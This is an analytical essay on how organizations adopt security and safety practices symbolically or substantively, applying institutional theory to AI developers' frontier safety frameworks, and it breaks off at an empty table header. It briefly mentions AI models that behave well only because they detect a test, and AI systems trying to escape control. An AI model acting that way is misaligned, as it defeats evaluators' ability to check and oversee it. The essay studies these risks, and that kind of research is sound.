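The date a company adopts a security practice is a poor guide to how well it carries out that practice. A company that required multi-factor authentication in 2015 may have covered only its administrators, while one that started in 2023 may have bought a cheaper, simpler system that covers everyone.

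### Symbolic adoption and hospital breaches

Angst and colleagues looked for symbolic adoption in the breach records of American hospitals from 2005 to 2013. They had data on 3,998 hospitals in the first year and 5,882 in the last, about 80% of the country's total, and counted 938 breaches. They measured investment by counting how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, including encryption, firewalls and fingerprint scanners.

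They could not observe whether a hospital had adopted its technology symbolically. They inferred it in three steps:

1. They assumed that hospitals belonged to two hidden classes, and used a statistical method called growth mixture modelling to find the two patterns of breaches over time that best fitted the data.
2. They estimated each hospital's probability of belonging to each class. In one class the likelihood of a breach rose steeply, and in the other it stayed fairly flat after 2006.
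3. They tested whether seven characteristics predicted membership of the class with rising breaches, as institutional theory led them to expect of symbolic adopters.

As Angst and colleagues had predicted, hospitals in the class with rising breaches tended to be smaller, older, for-profit, faith-based, slower to adopt other technology, and members of smaller hospital groups. Contrary to their seventh prediction, teaching hospitals were less likely to be in this class. They called hospitals in this class symbolic adopters and those in the other class substantive adopters, and concluded that symbolic adoption makes security investment less effective.

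The breach records alone can't support the labels. The method is designed to find groups with different breach patterns, so finding one group with more breaches is unsurprising. The evidence for calling that group symbolic comes entirely from the third step, and most of the characteristics there have other explanations. A small, old hospital may have bad security because it has little money and outdated computers, even if everyone there takes security seriously.

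The symbolic class must also be small. In the model, a hospital with an average number of technologies was about 38 percentage points more likely to have a breach in 2013 if it was in the symbolic class than if it was in the other. Only 121 hospitals had a recorded breach that year. Even if all of them were in the symbolic class, that class could contain at most about 320 hospitals (121 ÷ 0.378), or 5% of the total, provided the model fits that year's data. Many more hospitals may have adopted some of their technology for show without belonging to this class.

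Another difficulty is that Angst and colleagues counted a breach at a hospital group as one breach for every hospital in it, reasoning that most hospitals share an index of patients with the rest of their group. Recorded breaches rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006 and fell to 37 in 2007, perhaps because a few breaches at large groups were counted many times. One incident at a for-profit chain could therefore make dozens of hospitals look alike. This might explain why the estimated odds of being in the symbolic class were about 83 times as high for a for-profit hospital as for a similar nonprofit, with a margin of error from about 6 to more than 1,000. However, members of smaller groups were more often in the symbolic class, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

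The estimates for technology are surprising. In simplified form, the model for each class was

*log odds of a breach = a + bt + (c + dt) × number of technologies*

where *t* is the number of years since 2005, *c* is the effect of one more technology in 2005, and *d* is the yearly change in that effect.

| | Substantive class | Symbolic class |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in 2005 (*c*) | 0.38 | −0.12 (not significant) |
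| Yearly change (*d*) | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.06 |
| Implied effect in 2013 (*c* + 8*d*) | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Implied change in the odds of a breach in 2013 | +72% | +43% |

Angst and colleagues emphasized the yearly change, which was worse in the symbolic class. But the point estimates link each additional technology with a larger increase in breaches in the substantive class than in the symbolic class, even in 2013. Although these estimates are too imprecise to show that substantive adopters did worse, they make it hard to conclude that technology protected substantive adopters but not symbolic ones.

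Firewalls are unlikely to cause breaches. Angst and colleagues suggest that hospitals with more security technology may attract hackers. Such hospitals may also notice more breaches, and the study could include only reported ones. The researchers tested whether earlier breaches had led hospitals to buy more technology, and their results barely changed.

The study is weak evidence that integrating security into daily work matters more than owning products. A stronger test would check whether hospitals use what they own, for example by sampling laptops to see how many have encryption switched on. The data Angst and colleagues used did not even show whether a technology covered a whole hospital or a single department.

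### Five ways to respond to pressure

A company that faces a demand has more choices than complying and pretending to comply. Christine Oliver, a Canadian organization theorist, described five responses in *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991), partly because she thought institutional theory had paid too little attention to what organizations do in their own interest. Suppose a large customer demands an annual penetration test:

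| Response | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Acquiescence | It buys the test and fixes what the testers find |
| Compromise | It persuades the customer to accept a test every two years |
| Avoidance | It lets the testers see only a system it knows to be sound |
| Defiance | It openly refuses and risks losing the contract |
| Manipulation | It joins the committee that writes the customer's standard and gets the requirement weakened |

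Policy–practice decoupling is mostly a form of avoidance. According to Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Oliver predicted that organizations are more likely to comply if they expect to benefit, and more likely to resist if different outsiders make incompatible demands or a demand conflicts with the organization's own goals.

Winecoff and Watkins used these ideas in interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young AI companies. Many of the entrepreneurs considered "AI" a vague marketing term but used it anyway because investors and customers expected it. They valued careful scientific work and tried to maintain it inside the company while making bolder claims to outsiders. Decoupling can therefore also protect good work from outsiders who don't know how to judge it. A security team might similarly fill in a customer's outdated checklist and spend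 the rest of its time on more serious risks.

Evidence from other fields suggests that compulsion and inspection have different effects. Bromley and colleagues cite a study of the global spread of stock exchanges, which found decoupling more likely where coercion had caused the spread. Angst and colleagues cite research by Daniel Levin, who found that hospitals adopted quality management more substantively when an accrediting body actively inspected them and enforced its rules. Plausibly, companies write a policy when someone demands it, and inspection then gets them to follow it.

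### When courts accept the symbol

Companies can also change what counts as compliance without lobbying anyone. The American sociologist of law Lauren Edelman explained how this happened with laws against discrimination at work:

1. The law banned discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do.
2. Employers responded with visible measures, such as written policies, special offices and complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended to one another.
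3. The measures became so common that people came to see them as what a responsible employer does.
4. Lawyers then cited them in court, and judges began to treat their existence as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked.

Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organizations that the law regulates help determine what the law means. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and four colleagues examined a sample of federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures without examining whether they were adequate. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence in some harassment cases if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. This made policies and complaint procedures more valuable in court.

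A judge may be right to give weight to a complaint procedure. Employers that have one may discriminate less, and a court has few better ways to find out what happens inside a company. Edelman's objection applies most clearly when judges stop asking whether anyone uses the procedure, or what happens to those who do.

The same process can occur in security law, since many rules require only "reasonable" security. Ohio passed a law in 2018 that gives a company a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. The company must also comply with its programme, so the document alone should not be enough. Whether it is enough in practice depends on how closely courts examine compliance. Waldman has applied Edelman's argument to privacy law, where he thinks companies' paperwork increasingly substitutes for actual protection.

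Companies may write a security policy as a cheap substitute for following it. Suppose full compliance costs $40,000 a year, writing the policy alone costs $5,000, and a company that does neither faces an expected loss of $50,000 in court. If judges look for the practice, the company saves $10,000 by complying fully, but if the document alone satisfies them, it saves $45,000 by writing the policy and doing nothing more.

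### How a hollow policy can later bind

A company may come to follow a policy it first adopted for show. Meyer and Rowan noted that staff who support the official image often also commit to making things work behind the scenes. For this reason, Meyer and Rowan denied that the confidence an organization displays is fraudulent.

In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting method but at first kept allocating money informally. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people trained in the new method. These employees believed in the method, and as they grew in number and influence, the agency began to use it. In the same way, a security officer hired to satisfy a customer may lead a company to follow security policies it had adopted only on paper.

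*Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, a larger study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006), followed the workforces of 708 private American employers from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Increases were broader after employers made particular people responsible for diversity, for instance by appointing a committee or a full-time officer, and training worked better at those employers. Employers that appoint an officer may already be more committed to diversity, which could explain some of the increases, although following the same employers over time reduces this problem.

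Outsiders can also hold a company to what it has published. In 2009 intruders took control of administrative accounts at Twitter, whose privacy policy had promised to protect users' private information. The US Federal Trade Commission treated the broken promise as deceptive and in 2011 ordered the company to run a full security programme with regular outside assessments. In 2022 Twitter paid $150 million for violating the order by targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses that people had given it for security.

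The promise had legal force by then, but its effect on security is less clear. Peiter Zatko, formerly of the L0pht, became Twitter's head of security in 2020. In 2022, after the company dismissed him, he alleged that it had never complied with the order's security requirements. Twitter rejected his account.

Employees have a financial reason to come forward if the promise was to the US government. Brian Markus, a former security manager at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, sued on the government's behalf, alleging that the company had misrepresented how well it met the security requirements in its contracts. The company settled for $9 million in 2022, and Markus received $2.61 million. When informed employees can earn such a reward, a company that doesn't comply is far more likely to be caught than if it faced only occasional outside inspections.

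These cases show that a policy adopted only on paper can bind a company, but they don't show how often this happens. Lawsuits and whistleblowers publicize a few broken promises, while an unused backup policy at a dental clinic may never be noticed. Nobody seems to have followed a representative sample of paper-only security policies to see how many were eventually put into practice.

Enforcement can also make companies promise less. In the SolarWinds case, the fraud claims that survived the 2024 ruling concerned a statement on the company's website about its passwords and access controls, though no court decided whether the statement was false. Other companies can reduce the risk of similar claims by improving their controls or by publishing a vaguer statement, but a vaguer statement would give employees and customers less to hold them to.

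## What the theories predict for AI developers

The companies that develop the most capable AI models also publish promises that outsiders find hard to check. Many of these promises are in *frontier safety frameworks*, documents in which AI developers describe how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. If institutional isomorphism and diffusion theory describe companies in general, they should also help predict which safety practices spread among these developers, and how fast.

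Ideally, one would derive these predictions before knowing the outcome, which is only partly possible in late 2026. DiMaggio, Powell and Rogers can't have fitted their theories to AI developers, but anyone applying the theories now knows some of what has happened since 2023 and may choose assumptions that fit it. One can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by starting from the structure of the field and stating what would count against each prediction.

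### Who depends on whom

Perhaps a dozen companies train models near the frontier. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public is some of the best public evidence on what these companies depend on. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure and considers its dependence on the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC a significant vulnerability.

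Several of these suppliers are also rivals. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, regardless of how much it uses. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports a further commitment of up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, running into 2029. In total, Anthropic could owe about $370 billion to companies that make competing models, more than ten times its revenue over the previous twelve months. OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft, which accounted for about 81% of its cost of revenue in 2025, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, though this figure comes from a journalist's reporting, not a public filing.

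Suppliers with this much leverage could in principle make every developer adopt the same safety practices, as the card brands did with shops. But card fraud cost the brands' member banks money and threatened public trust in cards, so the brands had a reason to care about shops' security. A cloud company usually loses little when someone misuses a customer's model, and under contracts like Anthropic's it gets paid even if the customer holds a model back for more testing. Suppliers will therefore probably push developers toward similar hardware more than toward similar safety practices.

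Investors have less influence over Anthropic than one would expect from the amount they have invested. The company had raised $141 billion by mid-2026 and still had over $130 billion of it. Google and Amazon own non-voting shares, and the founders together control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the company's fixed commitments with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Customers could use that freedom to demand safety practices, but while they notice a model's price and quality immediately, they seldom know how well its developer tested it for rare dangers.

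The United States does not require a general licence to develop frontier models, while China makes developers register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. The European Union can fine developers under its AI Act. Governments are also customers, and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the risks Anthropic named to investors. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, false statements about its safety practices will put the company at greater risk under securities law.

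### Uncertain methods and a weak profession

AI developers know even less about which safety practices work than other companies know about security. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) explains that safety researchers have to show that a model will *not* do certain things, even when somebody pushes it to. A model that behaves well in a test may do so only because it has detected the test. Researchers can estimate how often companies suffer breaches, but nobody has a failure rate for catastrophes that have never happened.

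Navaie also checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping a capable system's goals and behaviour compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With one person judging only ten papers, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%, but they are clearly not routine. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations in some depth, so the researchers weren't hiding the uncertainty.

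The goal is also ambiguous. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release.

A strong profession could supply shared standards where evidence is missing. AI safety researchers have conferences, online forums and close personal networks, but no entry exam and no body that can expel a member. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles but concedes that a developer adopting it alone would bear costs that its competitors avoided.

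Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have technical skill and some public standing. They can test a released model without asking, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one or to examine how a model works inside. A developer who dislikes their findings can stop inviting them. People who posted flaws on Bugtraq didn't need the vendor's permission, since they could buy the software and take it apart. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute have public money and access to classified information about threats, but they also test unreleased models mostly by agreement, and the UK institute can't block a release.

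The movement of staff between companies is probably the strongest professional channel for spreading security norms among AI developers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and California, where many developers are based, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a pay package of more than $200 million that Meta used to hire one person from Apple.

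Developers also meet through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members Felstead lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members agreed in 2025 to share some safety information but have published few details of how they do it.

### The twelve predictors

DiMaggio and Powell proposed twelve hypotheses (Talking About Organizations, *Institutional Isomorphism*). The only one not introduced in the previous sections is that a field converges faster if its technologies are uncertain or its goals are ambiguous.

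| Condition | Present among AI developers? | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| An organization depends on another | Yes, on chip and cloud suppliers | Similar hardware, but similar safety practices only if suppliers demand them |
| Its resources come from few places | Yes, especially chips | The same, more strongly |
| The whole field relies on one source | Largely, on TSMC, though less so in China | The same across most of the field |
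| Members deal with state agencies | Increasingly, but with different states | Similar practices under the same government |
| It is unclear which means serve the ends | Yes | Developers copy those they think successful |
| An organization's goals are ambiguous | Yes, since "safe enough" has no agreed meaning | The same |
| Few models are visible | Yes, only a few detailed frameworks at first | Fast convergence on whatever is published |
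| Technologies or goals are uncertain across the field | Yes | Faster convergence generally |
| Employers rely on academic credentials | Partly; many staff have doctorates, but seldom in safety | Similar research habits, less similar safety practices |
| Managers take part in associations | Partly, through the Frontier Model Forum and conferences | Members more alike than non-members |
| The field is professionalized | Mostly not | Little effect so far |
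| Members have dense dealings and a clear order of dominance | Partly, and increasingly | Some convergence, probably growing |

Seven of the conditions hold at least largely, but they overlap as reasons to expect convergence. Three concern the same suppliers, who have little reason to demand safety. The other four concern uncertainty and the shortage of examples to copy. The case for convergence therefore depends mostly on companies copying one another, but in the studies that Heugens and Lander pooled, mimetic pressure had only a small average correlation with organizations becoming alike.

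The pressures can also conflict, as *Reconfiguring Digital Accountability* (2025) points out, but the table treats all twelve conditions as pushing the same way. For example, a law may require a company to keep its decisions traceable while the industry leaders it wants to copy use efficient but untraceable AI tools. The last row is uncertain too. In *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change*, Larsen (2021) described the standards, rules and associations around AI as little developed, and argued that fields in this state can move fast but are more likely to be contested. Those standards, rules and associations have developed since, but there is no agreed way to measure how far.

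Few of the people who have applied isomorphism to AI governance have tested it. Larsen's framework is conceptual and uses facial recognition in the United States as an illustration. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) uses mimetic isomorphism in a legal argument about technology companies that seek the legitimacy of a constitution. The studies with data are small. For *Approaching Emergent Risks*, McGee (2024) interviewed nine practitioners in British finance about how their organizations manage AI risk and examined where their practices had converged or diverged. Winecoff and Watkins inferred from their interviews with AI entrepreneurs that organizations adopt a practice better when regulation and professional norms both favour it. Neither study examined the developers of the most capable models.

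### Seven predictions

Combining the table with diffusion theory gives seven predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

1. **Documents converge fast.** Within two years of the first frontier safety framework, most developers should have one, with much the same main parts. If fewer than half do, or if the frameworks have little in common, the prediction fails.
2. **Costly and invisible practices converge slowly.** The main example is protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Evidence that this protection became alike as quickly as the documents did would count against the prediction.
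3. **Laws copy early movers and extend their practice to laggards.** This is wrong if laws mostly require things no developer had tried, or exempt the developers that had done least.
4. **Late adopters adopt more symbolically.** They should keep fewer of their promises than early adopters had kept after the same length of time.
5. **When a leading developer weakens a pledge, others follow.** If most competitors still keep a comparable pledge two years later, they weren't relying on the leader's example.
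6. **Practices travel with staff.** A developer that hires from another's safety team should take up that team's practices sooner than one that doesn't.
7. **Developers that answer to other governments or audiences converge less.** Chinese frameworks should resemble American ones less closely than the American ones resemble one another.

The two-year limits are somewhat arbitrary, and someone who already knew the record could choose limits that the theories' predictions would meet. Developments after late 2026 will be a fairer test.

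Documents should spread quickly because a framework takes little work to write, anyone can see it, and a developer can copy a published one without talking to the company that wrote it. But similar documents could also result from one government asking every developer for the same thing, or from developers thinking separately about the same dangers. Shared arbitrary details are better evidence of copying. For example, Anthropic modelled the safety levels in its original framework on the levels used for biological laboratories. If a competitor chose the same number of levels in the same order, the dangers alone would be unlikely to explain the match.

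Weight protection scores badly on most of Rogers's attributes. It is expensive, it slows researchers down, and its success is invisible, which suggests that it will spread slowly without outside pressure. The best objection is that developers already have a reason to protect their main asset, so they might converge quickly on their own. CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic told investors it could face state-sponsored hackers, and even people who take jobs there under false identities. But a developer's own losses don't include the harm a thief could do to everyone else, so self-interest would probably produce less protection than the danger warrants. The prediction applies only to developers that keep their weights secret, and Meta and DeepSeek have published the weights of many of their models.

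Lawmakers are as uncertain as developers about what works, which gives them a reason to write existing practice into law. Early movers may support this, because complying would cost them little and their competitors more. But laggards can lobby too, so the final law might borrow the headings of the best framework while requiring no more than the least willing developer would accept. Researchers who compared only the headings would wrongly count such a law as a success for the prediction, so they have to compare how strict the duties are.

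Evidence from hospitals and city governments is mixed on whether late adoption is more symbolic. In AI, a latecomer can hire people who have already written a framework and use tests that others invented. It may also have less money, in which case broken promises would be poor evidence of bad faith.

Competition could make pledges collapse without any copying. If a leader stops delaying risky models, its competitors lose more sales by continuing to delay theirs. Pledges that take little effort to keep, such as publishing a summary of test results, could help researchers tell the two explanations apart. A developer responding only to competition would keep those and drop the burdensome ones, while one that takes the leader's conduct as its standard might drop both. Contrary to the theory, some developers could also keep a pledge *because* the leader dropped it, to attract worried customers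 and staff.

Staff moves can make companies less alike. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, resigned, publicly criticized the company's priorities, and joined Anthropic. Such a move transfers expertise from one developer to another that may already have been more sympathetic to safety work. If the second developer then does more safety work and the first does less, the gap between them grows even though the practice has spread.

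The prediction about other governments has a weakness, because uncertainty can lead developers to copy each other across borders. A developer in Hangzhou reads many of the same research papers as one in San Francisco and has as much reason to copy a convincing framework. The two differ in who can punish them for omitting something. Chinese developers, for example, can't ignore their regulator's strong views on political content. Chinese and American developers might therefore adopt similar tests for dangerous capabilities but continue to differ widely on everything else.

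### Equal safety or equal speed

All seven predictions assume that developers care enough about legitimacy for it to affect what they do. They may care much more about keeping up with competitors. Felstead warns of a race to the bottom, in which developers sacrifice safety for the next product. That kind of competition would also make developers more alike, but by leading them all to release models equally fast.

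A rough calculation shows how strong this pull could be. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose that a safety test delays a new model by four weeks, and that during those weeks a tenth of the developer's sales go to a rival that skipped the test. The delay costs about $520 million in revenue. Most of that is a real loss, because the developer has to pay for its computing power anyway. Suppose also that the test saves the developer $200 million in expected lawsuits and repairs. For two equally large rivals, the results in millions of dollars are:

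| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 200 | −320 |
| Developer skips the test | 520 | 0 |

Each developer is $320 million better off skipping the test, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and gain nothing, although each would have gained $200 million if both had tested. Copying each other can't solve this, because each would be copying a rival that skips the test. A regulator that catches half of those who skip could solve it with a fine of more than $640 million, which would make testing the better choice for both.

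All the figures except the revenue are invented, but Anthropic's stated position fits the pattern. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. It also claims that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do much of the work of building their successors. CBS News reports that Anthropic warned that new models could then arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and put safeguards in place. Companies going public routinely list everything that could go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks this is.

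Developers could instead agree to test for the same length of time. Felstead worries that American antitrust law may discourage them, because competitors who jointly delay their products can look like a cartel restricting output. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution could deter them. Publishing a framework requires no such agreement. The law therefore most hinders the practices that most need coordination, which is another reason to expect documents to converge first.

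Competition can sometimes reward safety over speed. Customers who can leave at any time might do so after a serious incident, giving the safer developer more sales, but only if they learn about the incident and blame the right company. Customers react more reliably to quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, but thezvi considers that growth disappointing and attributes it partly to models that compared badly with competitors' in practical use.

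### Converging too early

Even if developers converge on safety and not only on speed, they might settle on the wrong practices, because the first detailed framework appeared when hardly anyone had evidence about what one should contain. In a field of twelve developers, a few imitators would be enough to make that framework look like the standard.

In *The Responsible AI Cage*, Charley Johnson makes a version of this argument about organizations that publish AI ethics principles. He draws on the management writer Dave Snowden, who warns that a system that converges too early can keep functioning but stops learning, because it has lost the variety needed to notice that its approach no longer fits. Johnson also has the impression that such documents seldom change decisions, though he calls this anecdotal. His argument about variety doesn't depend on that impression, because a group of developers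 could sincerely follow a poor template.

Variety helps only if somebody compares the results. Otherwise, each developer would go on believing in its own method. Suppose six developers use one method of testing for dangerous behaviour and six use another, and an outside evaluator gives each developer ten models with a hidden flaw. The first group finds 36 of its 60 flaws and the second finds 48. If the methods were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in fifty, so the second method is probably better. If all twelve had used the first method, they would have found about 72 of 120 flaws, and nobody would know whether that was a good result.

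Convergence also has advantages. Outsiders can compare frameworks more easily if they have the same parts, and a new developer with little expertise has somewhere to start. The damage may also be limited, because developers whose frameworks share headings can still try different tests and thresholds under each one. German companies' password policies, for example, covered similar points but seldom set the same rules.

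Writing a poor template into law would do more harm, because a developer that found a better method might have to keep using the old one as well, just as American hospitals must keep training their staff regardless of trial results. Joint testing poses a smaller risk of the same kind. Felstead argues that it would reveal blind spots peculiar to one developer, which seems right, but developers that all adopt the resulting test will also miss whatever it misses. Developers subject to other governments could then provide a useful comparison, if they and their American competitors agreed to let the same evaluators test their models.

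## How safety practices have spread among AI developers since 2023

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The evaluator METR had proposed the idea earlier that year. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more signed afterwards. The signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

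| When | Who published a framework | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Summer 2024 | Magic (an American coding start-up) and Naver (a South Korean internet company) | 5 |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Cohere (Canada) and G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 11 |
| March 2025 | Nvidia | 12 |
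| April to December 2025 | Nobody | 12 |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed these twelve companies in March 2025 and the same twelve in an updated edition that December. Some companies may have unpublished frameworks, because European rules let a developer send its framework to the regulator without making it public.

### Deadline or imitation

Nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after the Seoul pledge, between June 2024 and March 2025. Six of those nine came out in February 2025, the month of the pledge's deadline. If each company had picked one of those ten months at random, the chance of six or more picking February would be about one in 16,000.

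Adoption stopped after the deadline, which also suggests outside pressure. If developers had mainly been imitating one another, the pressure on the remaining companies should have been strongest once twelve others had a framework. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories that had published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In the Bass model, this pattern looks more like the effect of a one-year mandate than of a high *q*.

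The pledge was a mild mandate, since a company that broke it faced no fine. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a civil society group released a public tracker of the commitments after the deadline, so the most likely penalty was embarrassment. Companies that already planned to write a framework may also have been more willing to sign. The deadline therefore explains the timing of their frameworks better than the decision to publish them.

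The first three adoptions are harder to interpret. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, which had published three months earlier. But the White House had obtained safety promises from both companies in July 2023, and that autumn the UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies and gave them a list of processes to consider. Google DeepMind published its framework just before the Seoul summit. With only three companies and three government initiatives in eleven months, no statistical test could separate imitation from government influence.

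### Similar headings, different promises

When METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the first three frameworks, it found that they had much the same parts. METR later checked all twelve for nine of these shared elements:

| Element | Frameworks with it, March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds that call for stronger protection | 9 | 9 |
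| Protection of model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on released models | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 7 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 | 9 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | 12 |

In December the twelve frameworks contained 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82%. That figure slightly overstates adoption, because METR chose the elements from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common, so those three were certain to have them all. The other nine had 77%.

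Most of the rise since March probably comes from METR reading the same frameworks differently the second time. Four of the five additional elements are in the frameworks of Cohere, Meta and Nvidia, and METR lists no updates to those documents.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reached a much less favorable result for the same twelve companies. It scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

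Both results can be right, because METR checked whether a framework contains an element, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how specific and firm the promise is. For example, nine frameworks have conditions for halting deployment, but most developers say they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and leave the final decision to their executives.

A perfect score is not a realistic benchmark for the median of 18%. Few AI developers could meet standards that airlines took decades to develop, and one of the researchers had helped write the risk-management scheme behind the criteria. It is fairer to compare companies with what other developers have already promised. A company that adopted the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where a company could score 75% by adopting its peers'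 best promises and the median is 20%. Audit committees and risk officers are long established, so not knowing about them is a poor excuse for lacking them.

The frameworks also have similar gaps. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, and the rest scored 10% at most. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable in terms an outsider could check. The median score on countermeasures against people losing control of an AI system was 6%.

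Copying could produce shared gaps like these, but so could a shared lack of knowledge, since nobody has a proven way to control a system that is trying to escape control. The search for unknown risks is a better test of whether developers copied each other. OpenAI's first framework, which was public, had a team dedicated to this search. No competitor copied the provision, so if developers were copying the leaders, they were doing so selectively. OpenAI later dropped the provision.

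*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a University of Oxford memo by Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), compared five of the frameworks with international standards for managing risk. All five name severe risks, set thresholds to test models against and describe what happens when a model crosses one. They mostly don't explain why a threshold is where it is, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards cover those steps carefully but include little about frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues also suggest that developers assign responsibility in different ways, partly because some mainly sell AI while others are large companies with many products.

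*Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, sorts the practices into three areas: identifying and assessing risk, reducing it, and governance. It also summarizes current thinking on how to write a framework. A paper like this can become a template, because companies that write their frameworks later can include a section on each area.

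Some details of developers' safety policies seem to have been copied rather than arrived at independently. Microsoft grades dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, the same four labels as OpenAI's original scale. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, which makes copying more plausible. But security staff have long graded software flaws with those labels too, so both companies could have taken them from the security profession, which would be an example of normative pressure.

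### What companies did with an earlier promise

Nobody has yet measured how well developers follow their frameworks. The closest substitute is a study of the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, which included testing models for dangers, marking AI-generated images and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all sixteen signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

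OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. (The results section also gives an average of 22.9%, which can't be right, because even five companies with two-thirds each would bring the average only to 21%.)

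METR found that eleven of twelve frameworks promise to protect weights, but its count and these scores cover different companies and dates, so the gap between them may not be a case of decoupling. Of the eleven companies that scored zero, only Cohere, Meta and Nvidia have frameworks, and all three published them in 2025, after the scoring ended. Meta also releases the weights of many models, and several of the others, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mostly build products on models that other companies trained.

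The scores measure disclosure, too, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had publicly met every indicator, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. Nearly every developer has promised to protect its model weights, but how well they do so is unknown.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, and the other ten companies scored 41%. The members' scores were closer together, with a standard deviation of 7 points compared with 11 for the others. DiMaggio and Powell predicted that members of an association would be more alike, and the forum publishes guidance meant to help its members keep such promises. But the forum admits only developers of advanced models, and those companies had more in common before they joined.

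### From pledge to law

Governments then began to require what developers had promised. The European Union's AI Act has bound developers of the largest general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires a safety framework. Most large American developers signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. The main American laws are state laws:

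| Rule | Status | Outside evaluation of models |
|---|---|---|
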